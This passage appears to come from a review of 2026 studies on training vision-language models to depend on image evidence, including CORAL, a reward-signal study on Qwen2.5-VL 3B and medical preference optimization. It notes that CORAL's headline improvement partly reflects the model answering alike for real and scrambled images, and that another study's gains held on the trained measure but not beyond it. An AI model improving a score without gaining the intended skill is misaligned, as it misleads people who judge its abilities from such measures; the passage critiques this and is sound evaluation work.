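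The paper emphasises a more favourable result, a fall from 14% to 6% in the share of questions that the model got wrong with the real image but right with the scrambled one. But a model that gives the same answer to both images can't make this kind of error, so part of the fall comes from CORAL's answers changing less between images.

*From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL 3B. Training the model to depend on image evidence improved the measure it was trained on, but did not consistently give more benefit than an equal amount of other training.

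*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes a training method that targets the evidence more directly than swapping the whole image. The researchers add noise only to the part of the scan that contains the finding, such as a liver lesion, and train the model to prefer the correct answer for the clean image and the incorrect one for the noisy image. However, this teaches the model to give a wrong answer when the evidence is missing, whereas a doctor would want it to say that it can't tell. The study uses a medical model, HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B, and a general-purpose one, Qwen3-VL 4B. Because the models differ in size and origin, a difference between their results wouldn't isolate the effect of medical training.
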